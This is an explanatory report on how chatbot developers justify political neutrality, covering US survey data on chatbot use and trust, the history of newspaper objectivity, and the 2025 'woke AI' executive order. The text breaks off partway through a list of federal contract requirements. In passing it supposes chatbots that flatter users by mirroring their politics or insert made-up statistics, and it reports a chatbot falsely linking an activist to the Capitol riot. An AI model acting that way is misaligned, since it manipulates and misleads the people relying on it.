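# Political neutrality and user trust in AI chatbots: what developers promise and what the evidence shows

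## What do "neutral", "objective" and "trusted" mean when said of a chatbot?

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT has the most users in the United States; its rivals include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. People use chatbots to look things up, write and do their jobs, and some ask them about politics, such as where a candidate stands, whether a tariff raised prices or whom to vote for. A politically neutral chatbot favours no party, ideology or side of a contested political question. Developers, the companies that build chatbots, often say that they pursue neutrality, and one reason they give is that people will use a chatbot to learn and think only if they trust it not to push a political line.

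Surveys and experiments can test parts of that argument, and most existing ones come from the United States in 2025 and 2026. "Neutral" and "trusted" each have several meanings, so a finding about one meaning can easily be mistaken for a finding about another.

### How a developer shapes political answers

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The model learns to do this from its training data, an enormous body of books, websites and other writing. The mix of political content in that writing affects the chatbot's answers. Developers select and filter the text, but there is far too much of it for anyone to balance argument by argument.

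The developer then trains the model on human ratings. People compare several answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kind of answer they preferred more likely. If the raters tend to prefer answers with a certain political slant, the model shifts that way, even if nobody at the company intended it.

Developers also write behaviour rules, which set out, for example, how the model should handle a question about abortion and when it should withhold an opinion. In training, these rules guide the raters or serve as criteria for a second model that scores the answers. The quickest way to change a chatbot's behaviour is to rewrite its system prompt, which a company can do in an afternoon. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation and that the user normally does not see.

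A chatbot product can also give the underlying model information about the user. According to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), ChatGPT draws on a memory of the user's earlier conversations, and even with memory off, a model can often access the user's full name and rough location. Two people can therefore ask the same chatbot the same question and get different answers. A researcher who queries the model through the programming interface (API) may be testing a version that neither of them uses.

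### The aim, the measurement and the impression

A company that calls its chatbot neutral may be describing a goal. OpenAI calls its goal objectivity, meaning that evidence and fair coverage should govern answers, not the politics of the model or the user. Anthropic calls its goal even-handedness, meaning that opposing political requests should get answers of the same depth, engagement and quality. The goals differ because even-handedness compares answers with each other rather than with the evidence. A neutrality claim is a public statement that a chatbot has reached such a goal or come close.

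Measured slant is the political lean found by scoring a chatbot's answers with a stated test. CITP, for instance, had two AI models rate each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The same answers can get a different score on a different test.

Perceived slant is the lean that people report seeing in a chatbot or its answers. It depends on the reader as well as the text.

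An invented example shows how much these can differ. A user in Ohio asks, "Should my state abolish the death penalty?" The answer gives 100 words to the case for abolition (courts sometimes convict innocent people, and capital trials are expensive) and 100 to the case for keeping it (some crimes deserve death, and executions deter murder), and recommends neither. On a test that compares the length of the two cases and counts the arguments in each, this answer has no slant.

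The answer does worse on a test of evidence. Whether executions deter murder is a factual question that researchers dispute, yet the answer states that they do as flatly as it states that courts have convicted innocent people, which nobody disputes. By that standard the answer leans towards keeping the death penalty. If the developer adds a sentence saying that studies have not settled the matter, the case for keeping the penalty carries a caveat and the case for abolition carries none, so a test that counts caveats on each side will show a lean towards abolition. The developer could restore the symmetry by adding some doubt about wrongful convictions too, but that would make the answer less accurate. When one side's factual claims are better supported than the other's, an answer cannot both report the difference and treat the sides identically.

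This answer does not show whether the chatbot is even-handed in Anthropic's sense. To check, someone would have to request a speech for abolition and one against it, and compare the two.

Readers may also see opposite slants in the same 200-odd words. A firm supporter of capital punishment may take the new caveat as a sign of a liberal chatbot, while a firm opponent may object that the answer lists retribution as a respectable reason at all. In a country that abolished the death penalty decades ago, even treating the question as open might strike many people as taking a side.

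Some answers are clearly not neutral. One that gave ten arguments for abolition and none against would fail all of these standards, and most readers would notice. In closer cases, an answer can meet one standard and fail another, so a claim of neutrality means little unless the company says which standard it is using.

### Stated trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Stated trust is how far people say in a survey that they trust a chatbot. Reliance is whether they accept its answers, act on them and come back for more. Trustworthiness is whether the answers deserve that trust and reliance, which depends on whether they are accurate, complete and clear about what is uncertain. A developer can see reliance in its own usage records, but it has to ask people about stated trust and check answers against the facts to assess trustworthiness.

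People can rely on chatbots more while still saying they have little trust in them. *Americans and AI 2026*, from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. Americans grew more pessimistic about AI over roughly the same period, according to *State of the facts 2026* (AP-NORC, 2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Only 9% of respondents were very or extremely confident that information from AI is factual.

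Some of the gap between trust in chatbots and use of them exists because some of the Americans who distrust chatbots don't use them. Half the country does not use chatbots, and distrust is part of the reason. Gottfried and colleagues found that 45% of non-users gave doubts about accuracy as a major reason, behind lack of interest (60%) and worries about personal data (54%). Users are more positive, with 58% saying that chatbots help how informed they are and 10% saying that chatbots hurt. The rest of the gap has an ordinary explanation, which is that people can use a chatbot because it is quick, or because their office supplies it, and double-check whatever matters.

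Stated trust can also exceed reliance. For example, someone may consider a chatbot perfectly fair but never think to ask it about an election.

Trustworthiness can vary without users knowing. *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* (Greenwood, 2026) reports on a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. The institute assessed 2,400 election-related prompts and responses from six default consumer models. In English, the share of accurate and complete answers ranged from 61% for Meta's Muse Spark to 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with an average of about 71%. In Spanish, the average fell to about 45%. A Spanish speaker who turns to a chatbot because English-speaking colleagues praise it has the same grounds for trust as they do, but on average gets accurate and complete answers less often.

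The failures in that test were mostly mild. Of the English answers, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were out of date and 6% were wrong. Among the wrong answers, Muse Spark twice gave the date of Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3. That error favours no party, but it could send a voter to the polls a day late, so evidence that a chatbot leans neither way doesn't show that people should rely on it.

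### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Gottfried and colleagues found that 24% of American adults use a chatbot every day, 42% use one to search for information and 13% use one to get news. Far more adults use ChatGPT (44%) than Gemini (24%), Grok (8%) or Claude (6%), so a slant in ChatGPT's answers reaches many more people than the same slant in Claude's.

Political use is harder to measure. For election information, CITP gives a range from 8% of adults, from Pew, to 40%, from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, two nonprofits that work on civic life and elections. The lower figure comes from *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), which reports on a survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, about three weeks before the midterm elections. It amounts to 15% of chatbot users, according to a local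 news report on the poll, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Of those seeking election information, 76% wanted candidates' positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard. Two in five, or around 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

Other polls from the same period vary just as widely, largely because of how they worded their questions, so a fivefold gap need not mean that one poll is wrong. The polling firm Verasight asked about politics in general in *Views on AI in elections*. Gallup asked about reliance on AI for news, in a poll covered in Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026). The newsletter caucusai (2026) published a survey about what voters planned to do in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. Pew Research Center had asked Americans about news in August 2025.

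| Poll | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Van Green (Pew), October 2026 | Using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% of adults |
| caucusai, May 2026 | Planning to seek political information from chatbots | 15% of registered voters |
| Verasight, March 2026 | Any use of chatbots to inform oneself about politics | about 44% of adults |
| Semafor (Gallup), May 2026 | Relying on AI for news "a great deal" or "a fair amount" | 7% of adults |
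| Semafor (Gallup), May 2026 | Any use of AI for news | up to 43% of adults |
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | Getting news from chatbots often or sometimes | 9% of adults |
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | The same, with "rarely" included | 25% of adults |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew), February 2026 | Answering "yes" to using chatbots to get news | 13% of adults |

The Gallup rows show most clearly how much the share depends on which answers the reader counts. One question put to one group of people gives a share of 7% or as much as 43%. That gap is about as wide as the one between the two election figures.

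The Pew rows on news also seem to depend on how the question was asked. In August 2025, a quarter of adults said they got news from chatbots at least rarely, but six months later only 13% said yes when Pew asked whether they ever did. Chatbot use was growing over these years, so it is unlikely that the share really fell by half. Someone who has gotten news from a chatbot twice will probably choose "rarely" on a scale but answer "no" to a yes-or-no question.

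Other features of a question also affect the answers. "Politics" covers far more than "the 2026 elections". "Have you ever" includes people who tried something only once, unlike "are you using". A question about "AI" may also count the summaries that search engines show above their results, which 60% of adults say they read, whereas a question about chatbots should exclude them. Verasight's question began "When using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics" and then asked why. People who never do this had to choose an answer that said so, and some respondents will accept a premise rather than reject it.

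The 8% figure is the better estimate of deliberate chatbot use for a particular election, and something near 40% is plausible for any political use. With roughly 265 million adults in the country, even 8% is about 20 million people.

### Reading the numbers

Experiments often report a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. By a rough convention, 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. CITP found, for example, that turning on ChatGPT's memory changed the slant of answers by 0.12 SD beyond the variation between repeated answers without memory, or about 0.1 of a point on CITP's seven-point scale. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. If the interval around a difference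 includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference. A poll's margin of error is half the width of such an interval. In Pew's October 2026 poll, it was 1.5 points for all adults but 5.7 points for the 427 people who had used chatbots for election information. Two in five of those 427 wanted help choosing a candidate, so the true share among such users could be anywhere from 34% to 46%.

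## How do developers argue that users will trust only a neutral chatbot?

In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), a post about a new test for political bias, OpenAI gave its reason for keeping ChatGPT politically neutral. People use ChatGPT to learn and explore ideas, the company wrote, and "that only works if they trust ChatGPT to be objective". The post has data on ChatGPT's answers but none on what users trust, so OpenAI is assuming the link between objectivity and trust.

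Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed mainly because it thinks a chatbot should leave people free to make up their own minds. This reason and the goal of winning users' trust support the same behaviour most of the time. They can conflict, for example when a user would like the chatbot to agree with them, and then the chatbot's behaviour may depend on which reason the developer is acting on.

### OpenAI's rules on political questions

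OpenAI refers readers to its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, for the details of its commitment. In the version published later that October, the section "Seek the truth together" forbids the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own. Steering includes manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and playing up some viewpoints while leaving out others. It also includes refusing to discuss a controversial topic, because OpenAI thinks a refusal quietly favours the status quo.

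The right response depends on the question. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should answer according to the evidence. If asked whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but if asked whether slavery should be legal, it should say clearly that slavery is wrong. When a topic has several significant views, the model should present the strongest arguments for each and give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it.

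To keep its model neutral on open questions, OpenAI has to decide which questions are open. Someone who regards euthanasia as murder may not see why the model should stay neutral on it but not on slavery. OpenAI concedes that the policy may be controversial because the model will stay neutral on some things that people find morally wrong. It defends the policy by arguing that an AI assistant should "assist humanity, not … shape it".

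Neutrality is also only a default. A user who writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind should get an argument for taxes. A business that builds its own product on OpenAI's model can instruct it to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the people using that product may not know. But OpenAI is stricter with ChatGPT itself, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats the company's commitment never to use its own system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity there.

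The Model Spec justifies its rule against agendas on the grounds that forming opinions is "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity", rather than on the grounds of trust. It mentions trust nearby, in the rules on honesty and in a warning that sycophancy "erodes trust". In the March 2026 post, OpenAI links trust to objectivity, describing truthfulness and objectivity as "anchors for trust and predictability" that only an explicit instruction can override. The chatbot can therefore become more playful when a user jokes around, without being asked, but it should not give more conservative facts to a user who sounds conservative.

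OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 change that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which political questions often contain. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

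林 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, a Taiwanese news article, that the rule on objectivity remains a strong default after the revision. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what the user would like. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

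The rule against guessing matters more than it used to, though. Newsroom America reports that a new subsection covers how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's understanding of what a user wants. A chatbot that remembers a user's complaints about the governor could use them to guess the user's politics. It is supposed to use such memories to work out what the user is asking for, but ignore them when deciding which side of an argument to favour, which is a subtle distinction to train into a model.

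### Anthropic's even-handedness

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published a month after OpenAI's post, Anthropic wrote that it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as "fair and trustworthy". It did not claim that people will learn from Claude only if they see it that way. It explained that people in a political discussion want to feel that the other party respects their views and is not patronising or pressuring them. It also argued on moral grounds that a model fails "to respect the user's independence" and to help users form their own judgments if it gives some views an unfair advantage, whether by arguing better for one side or by refusing to engage with the other.

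Anthropic lists six behaviours that it wants from Claude on its own platforms:

- avoid unsolicited political opinions, and lean towards balanced information
- stay accurate and comprehensive on any topic
- make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks for it
- present several perspectives where people lack agreement on the facts or the morals
- prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones
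- engage respectfully with a range of views, and generally avoid unsolicited judgment or persuasion

Anthropic's standard for the best-case rule is called the Ideological Turing Test. Claude passes if it can describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. For example, Claude would fail if only supporters of abortion rights found its summary of the case against abortion fair.

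Anthropic puts these behaviours into Claude's system prompt. It also uses what it calls character training, which rewards the model for answers closer to a set of written traits. The company has published seven traits that bear on politics, all written in Claude's voice and in use since early 2024. In one, Claude tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. In another, it acknowledges the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. A third is against producing political advertising or propaganda, and a fourth is against giving personal opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control.

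One of the seven goes further than the list of behaviours by having Claude hold that "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives", and that its role is to inform. That is in tension with the 2026 constitution, which Anthropic treats as the final authority on Claude's character. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to point out things that people might not want to hear, and to engage critically with ideas instead of offering "empty validation". They call it "epistemic cowardice" to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone.

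Claude could reconcile the two by disputing a user's facts but not the user's values. That works when someone has the unemployment rate wrong, but less well when someone believes that immigrants are ruining the country, because that belief is partly a factual claim and partly a judgment about what a country should be like. Anthropic describes Claude's traits as experimental and says it revises them regularly, so the older wording may be dropped.

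The constitution also repeats the 2025 post's wish that Claude be "seen as fair and trustworthy", but adds the word "rightly" before "seen". Elsewhere, Askell and Carlsmith explain that trust in an AI can be healthy in the same way as trust in a good doctor or encyclopedia. People don't need to check everything, as long as the source is reliable and their trust would respond if it stopped being so. On this view, a developer should not simply try to raise trust. Given the errors that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found in election answers, it is sensible for users to check other sources before voting.

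### The trust argument, step by step

OpenAI's two sentences leave some steps out. Written in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People use chatbots to learn and explore ideas.
2. They can learn from a chatbot only if they trust it.
3. They will trust it only if they see it as objective.
4. They will see it as objective only if it behaves neutrally.

It follows that a chatbot that does not behave neutrally cannot do what people use it for. All four premises are empirical, so polls and experiments could show any of them to be wrong. The conclusion that developers should make chatbots neutral also requires the value judgment that helping people learn is worthwhile, which few people would dispute.

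The claim that people use chatbots to learn is well supported, since many Americans in Pew's surveys use one to look things up. But far fewer use one for election information, which leaves a gap in the argument. A student who suspects that ChatGPT leans left may still trust it completely on quadratic equations. OpenAI's sentence is about learning in general, so the argument works only if distrust of the chatbot's politics spreads to other subjects. Otherwise, it covers only the fairly small part of learning that touches on politics.

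The claim that learning requires trust seems too strong, since the gap between use and stated trust suggests that many people get something out of a chatbot they don't much trust. It is more plausible that trust lets people learn more from a chatbot with less effort. Experiments can test this weaker claim by varying how biased a chatbot seems and recording what people do with its answers (see "Does seeming neutral raise trust, and does seeming biased lower it?").

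Those experiments also help test whether trust depends on perceived objectivity, or whether people trust a chatbot that agrees with them and call it objective afterwards (see "Do users trust neutrality, or agreement with themselves?"). The last premise is that people will see a chatbot as objective only if it behaves neutrally. Checking this requires polls to show which chatbots people see as slanted (see "Do people see chatbots as objective?") and tests of the answers to show which ones are (see "How do developers measure neutrality, and what do their figures show?" and "What do outside tests of the same chatbots find?"). If the two sets of results are only weakly related, the premise is doubtful.

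Even if every "only if" premise is true, the argument shows only that trust requires neutrality. A perfectly neutral chatbot can still lose people's trust by getting facts wrong. To promise that neutrality will win trust, a company would need stronger premises, namely that neutral behaviour makes people see the chatbot as objective and that this makes them trust it. The hostile media effect, in which committed partisans see balanced coverage as slanted against them, is a reason to doubt the first of these.

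There is also nothing in the trust argument to rule out a chatbot that mirrors each user's politics. Suppose conservatives get conservative answers, liberals get liberal ones, and both groups find their answers sensible and tell pollsters that the chatbot is fair. This would suit a company well, because the product would have the trust that OpenAI says it needs without being neutral.

### Respect for users' independence

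Anthropic's moral point does explain what is wrong with a chatbot that mirrors its users' views. Such a chatbot does nothing to help users form their own judgments, because it repeats what they already believe and omits whatever might have changed their minds.

If research showed that people trust a slanted chatbot as much as a neutral one, the trust argument would fail, but the argument from independence would not. That argument concerns how a company ought to treat its users, regardless of how they feel about it. Similarly, a doctor has a reason not to hide treatment options from patients even if they would never find out.

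This argument depends on the empirical premise that a chatbot's answers can influence what people think. If they never changed anyone's mind, a slant would be little more than an irritation. Askell and Carlsmith stress that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This applies even more to ChatGPT, which has far more users.

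Scale also seems to be a fair reason for a chatbot to be more reserved than a friend about its political views. A friend is one voice among many, whereas a single model could give the same nudge in millions of private conversations, where nobody else is present to argue. Scale is a weaker reason for refusing to give a view to someone who has sincerely asked for one. Respecting someone's independence does not normally require silence about one's own views. A friend can tell you how she is voting and why, and you are still free to vote the other way. One could even argue that a chatbot that states a view openly, with its reasons, treats users more like adults than one that won't commit itself.

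The two justifications differ most clearly when a user wants agreement. A user might type, "Rent control always backfires, doesn't it?" The chatbot could agree and list the ways it backfires, or it could explain how rent control affects both sitting tenants and the supply of housing, and leave the user to weigh the effects. If this user would trust the agreeable chatbot more and come back to it more often, a developer who cares only about trust has a reason to make the chatbot agree. A developer who cares about the user's independence still has a reason to give the fuller answer.

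OpenAI's rules require something close to the fuller answer. According to the Model Spec, the factual content of a reply should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model should not change its stance solely to agree. OpenAI can reconcile this with the trust argument because it holds that sycophancy erodes trust. That is another empirical claim, and the argument from independence does not depend on it. The claim may well be true in the long run, if people eventually notice that the chatbot agrees with everyone, but someone who never sees the answers other people get may never notice.

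The same user could also explicitly ask for a one-sided essay against rent control, and both companies would generally have their models write it. This is compatible with respecting the user's independence, because the user knows they asked for a one-sided essay and can ask for the opposite one next.

The two justifications also differ on slants too subtle for users to notice. Such a slant doesn't reduce users' trust, so the trust argument gives no reason to remove it. For someone concerned about independence, it is worse than an obvious slant, because users cannot correct for it. The justifications also favor different responses when many readers wrongly see a balanced answer as biased. A company worried about trust has a reason to rewrite the answer until it looks balanced, even if the new version is less accurate, while one worried about independence has a reason to explain the answer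 better and otherwise leave it alone.

### A goal, a claim and a wish

Developers' statements about neutrality also differ in what they assert. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" is a goal. The same post also claims some success, reporting that OpenAI's models "stay near-objective" on neutral or slightly slanted prompts. Anthropic's sentence about people across the spectrum seeing Claude as fair is a wish about public opinion.

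Different evidence bears on a company's goal of neutrality, its claim to have achieved that goal, and its wish for users to see its chatbot as fair. OpenAI could sincerely hold the goal even if a test found bias in ChatGPT, but the test might refute a claim of success if its prompts were of the kind that the claim covers. A poll in which Republicans call Claude left-wing would show that Anthropic's wish had not come true, but it would not settle whether Claude's answers lean left. A company could also get its wish by making a slanted chatbot that sounds fair. The word "rightly" in Claude's constitution rules that out, at least as an aspiration.

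OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of how its models behave, and denies that it is a claim about perfect behaviour today. That distinction is easily lost in news coverage. Fox News presented the October 2025 post as part of a broader push to assure users that ChatGPT "doesn't take sides". It reported that emotionally charged questions could still produce moderate bias, but it also wrote that neutrality "is built into" the Model Spec. Readers unfamiliar with that document could easily take this to mean that neutrality is built into ChatGPT.

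### Does OpenAI's test measure objectivity?

OpenAI's claim of success depends on its test, in which a model marks ChatGPT's answers down for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political language, presenting political opinions as ChatGPT's own, covering only one side where several legitimate views exist, and declining to engage with a political question without a valid reason.

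In *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, an article for the technology site Ars Technica, Edwards (2025) objects that none of the five assesses accuracy. In his view, they assess whether ChatGPT behaves like an opinionated person or like a tool, and what OpenAI calls bias is mostly sycophancy. He concludes that the work has little to do with truth-seeking, despite the heading in the Model Spec.

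A hypothetical case shows why this objection is serious. A user asks whether steel tariffs raised the price of cars. ChatGPT replies calmly, offers no opinion, and gives the supporters' and critics' cases at similar length, but includes a made-up statistic in each. The answer has none of the five faults as OpenAI describes them, yet the user ends up believing two false claims. OpenAI's only reason for wanting objectivity is that people use ChatGPT to learn, so it can't dismiss this kind of failure as irrelevant.

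There are good replies to part of the criticism. OpenAI notes that an answer can be biased "even when individual facts are correct", through one-sided framing or selective evidence. An answer about immigration that listed ten real crimes by immigrants and nothing else would pass a fact-check, but the test for one-sided coverage should catch it. Many political questions, such as whether the rich should pay more tax, also have no correct answer to check against. OpenAI's March 2026 post also mentions separate assessments of truthfulness and sycophancy, so the company does not rely on this test alone.

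Edwards also writes that OpenAI never defines bias, which is a little unfair, because OpenAI uses the five faults as a working definition. But that definition is narrower than the Model Spec's meaning of "objective", under which an answer also has to follow the evidence. The test for one-sided coverage also applies only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, so someone must first judge which viewpoints are legitimate. People on opposite sides of an issue often disagree about that.

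A good score on this test is therefore evidence that ChatGPT seldom volunteers political opinions, eggs users on, dismisses them or leaves out a side, which is a narrower claim than OpenAI's. Most of these behaviors put pressure on a user's judgment, so the test fits the argument from independence better than the claim that people can trust ChatGPT to be objective.

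## What commercial and political reasons do companies have to promise neutrality?

Developers' posts leave out some of their reasons for promising neutrality. A chatbot with a reputation for partisanship could drive away customers, attract lawsuits and lose its developer government contracts. These interests could explain the promises even if neutrality did nothing for users' trust. The stated reasons may still be sincere, because a company can care about both its users' independence and its own contracts.

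American newspapers made a similar promise about a century ago, and historians disagree about why.

### Why American newspapers turned to objectivity

For most of the nineteenth century, American newspapers openly supported a party. Even in the 1890s, a typical Republican paper often left Democratic candidates out of its election news, and Democratic papers did the same to Republicans, according to Schudson (2001) in *The objectivity norm in American journalism*. Fuller, in *News Values*, thinks most readers probably chose a paper for its slant. They presumably still learned a good deal from it, which weakens the claim that people can learn only from a source they consider objective.

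The most popular explanation of the change is commercial. Publishers who wanted both Democratic and Republican readers, and the advertising that came with them, had to stop insulting either party. A related explanation is that the telegraph led to wire services, which sold the same reports to papers of every party and so had to keep them free of opinion.

Schudson, a sociologist and historian of journalism, doubts both. Daily readership rose from 3.5 million in 1880 to 33 million in 1920, which meant that many styles of newspaper could make money. He thinks strident partisanship was very likely the most lucrative, and it was the style of William Randolph Hearst and Joseph Pulitzer, who led in circulation. He also argues that profit might explain why publishers adopted a habit, but not why journalists came to regard it as a moral duty.

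His own explanation is that objectivity gave journalists professional standing. By the 1920s, reporters wanted some of the prestige of science and wanted to distance themselves from press agents, whom businesses and government offices were hiring in large numbers. Newspaper editors founded their first national association in 1922–23 and adopted a code under which news reports should be "free from opinion or bias of any kind". The norm also helped editors control junior reporters, and in the 1930s publishers used it against unions by asking how a union member could be objective.

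*Objectivity, Professionalism, and Truth Seeking* (Anderson and Schudson, 2019) discusses two explanations for journalistic objectivity besides technology, commerce and professional standing. One treats objectivity as the natural result of progress. The other stresses American politics, in which reforms such as primary elections had weakened the parties. The paper also cites comparative research which found that German journalists are as professional as American ones but do not share their attachment to objectivity. The American case is therefore poor evidence for a general rule about what readers trust.

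The commercial explanation applies only partly to chatbots. OpenAI has customers in both parties and would like to keep them. A newspaper publisher who wanted readers from both parties needed articles that both would tolerate, because everyone got the same edition. But a chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, so it could keep both groups by agreeing with each. A wide market therefore gives a developer a reason to avoid a partisan reputation, but that is not quite the same as a reason to be neutral. Business customers may give developers a stronger reason for neutrality. A bank that uses a model to answer its customers' questions presumably wants the model to avoid politics entirely.

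Part of Schudson's professional explanation also applies to chatbot developers. He observes that organisations too large to train newcomers informally tend to write their norms down. Developers have to instruct many raters, as well as the models themselves, so they would need explicit rules on political questions whatever their motives. But reporters held the norm themselves, and their loyalty to readers and to each other gave them some independence from their publishers. A chatbot has no professional peers, and the company that promises neutrality also writes the rules and can change them.

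### Neutrality as protection

Claims of objectivity can also protect the people who make them. In 1972 the sociologist Gaye Tuchman published an article, translated into Spanish as *La objetividad como ritual estratégico*, about how reporters cope with deadlines, possible libel suits and reprimands from their superiors. She observed that reporters could defend a story by pointing to the procedures they had followed, such as quoting other people instead of giving their own opinions, and she called this a strategic ritual. It protects reporters even when a story is wrong, because they can follow the procedure by accurately quoting two people who are both lying.

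A developer accused of bias can reply that its model presents both sides and that a model grader found few faults, much as a reporter can produce a notebook with a quotation from each party. Such routines do prevent some abuses, but they aren't evidence that the answers are accurate. Chatbots are also harder for critics to examine than newspapers were, because usually only one person sees each answer, whereas newspaper critics could all read the same story.

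The historian Theodore Porter argued in his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers* that officials turn to impersonal rules and calculations when outsiders do not trust their judgment. One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and harbours. When railroads, power companies and rival agencies attacked its projects, the Corps responded with increasingly strict calculations of costs and benefits. French state engineers had more secure standing, so they could rely more on their own discretion.

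AI companies are in much the same position as the Army Corps of Engineers. Nobody elected them to decide what counts as fair coverage of abortion, and few Americans have much confidence in what AI tells them. With a percentage score for even-handedness, a company can ask the public to trust a method instead of its staff's judgment. But the Corps's opponents could challenge its calculations in front of Congress. A developer that designs, runs and scores its own test has a weaker claim to trust, unless it publishes enough for others to repeat the test.

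Tarleton Gillespie examined a different kind of neutrality claim in his 2010 article *The politics of "platforms"*. He asked why companies such as YouTube called themselves platforms, and found that the word suited several audiences. Users could take it to mean an open stage, advertisers a place to sell, and lawmakers a neutral carrier that should not be held responsible for what other people said on it. The word also drew attention away from YouTube's choices about which videos to remove or promote.

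Printers had tried something similar much earlier. In his 1731 *Apology for Printers*, quoted by Schudson, Benjamin Franklin wrote that printers cheerfully serve "all contending Writers that pay them well". In the same passage, he insisted on good taste and refused to print character assassination, so he was exercising editorial judgment while denying it.

The word "neutral" can appeal to several audiences. A user may take it to mean fair, a corporate customer may take it to mean safe, and a Republican official may take it to mean "not woke". A platform such as YouTube could point out that somebody else had made a video, but chatbot developers can't easily use that excuse because their own models generate the responses.

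### The executive order and the disputes of 2025

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that developers have built in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put objectivity, scientific inquiry and accuracy about history first, and admit uncertainty where the reliable evidence has gaps or conflicts.
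- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order makes an exception for judgments that the user can see, and it lets vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A company could therefore in principle sell the government a model with an openly stated slant, which makes the order closer to a labelling rule than to a ban on slanted models. The order covers only what the government buys, and it advises restraint in regulating models in the private market.

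The order's idea of neutrality is open to dispute. Its definition of DEI includes discrimination and the distortion of facts, which nearly everyone opposes, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Many Americans consider systemic racism a fact, while many others consider it a myth. A model that treated the idea as a dogma to avoid would satisfy some officials but seem slanted to much of the public.

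Sixteen days later, Meta settled a lawsuit with Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. Starbuck had sued for defamation in April 2025 because Meta's chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Under the settlement, he became an adviser to Meta on ideological and political bias in its AI, although he had sued over a factual error, and one such error doesn't establish political bias. The case shows how a company can have a legal reason to be seen working on neutrality. It doesn't show that the order led to the settlement, and Starbuck had sued three months before the order.

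In October, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay describing AI as powerful and frightening, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the company of using fear to win regulation that suited it. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that days later he said its real agenda was to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states such as California. The quarrel was largely about regulation. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and supported a California law that makes large developers publish their safety protocols.

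Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a long statement in which he listed the company's work with the administration and cited studies that found its models were not "uniquely politically biased". This is a weaker claim than the headline's "not woke", because it only compares Claude with its rivals and would be true if all the models leaned the same way by the same amount.

Anthropic published its post on even-handedness about three weeks after that statement. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, linked the post to the campaign against "woke AI" and wrote that complaints about bias could become high-profile business risks. She thought Anthropic attracted particular criticism because of its safety warnings, its Democratic-leaning investors and its limits on some uses by law enforcement. If she is right, making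 Claude's answers more balanced would resolve only one of the critics' complaints about Anthropic.

### What M-26-04 requires

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how agencies buy things, issued its guidance on the order on 11 December 2025. The title of the memorandum (M-26-04), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, presents the policy as a matter of trust. OMB's director, Vought (2025), kept both of the order's principles but dropped the words "such as DEI" from the one on neutrality.

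Every new federal contract for a language model must now include terms on compliance with the principles. Agencies must ask the vendor for at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the model
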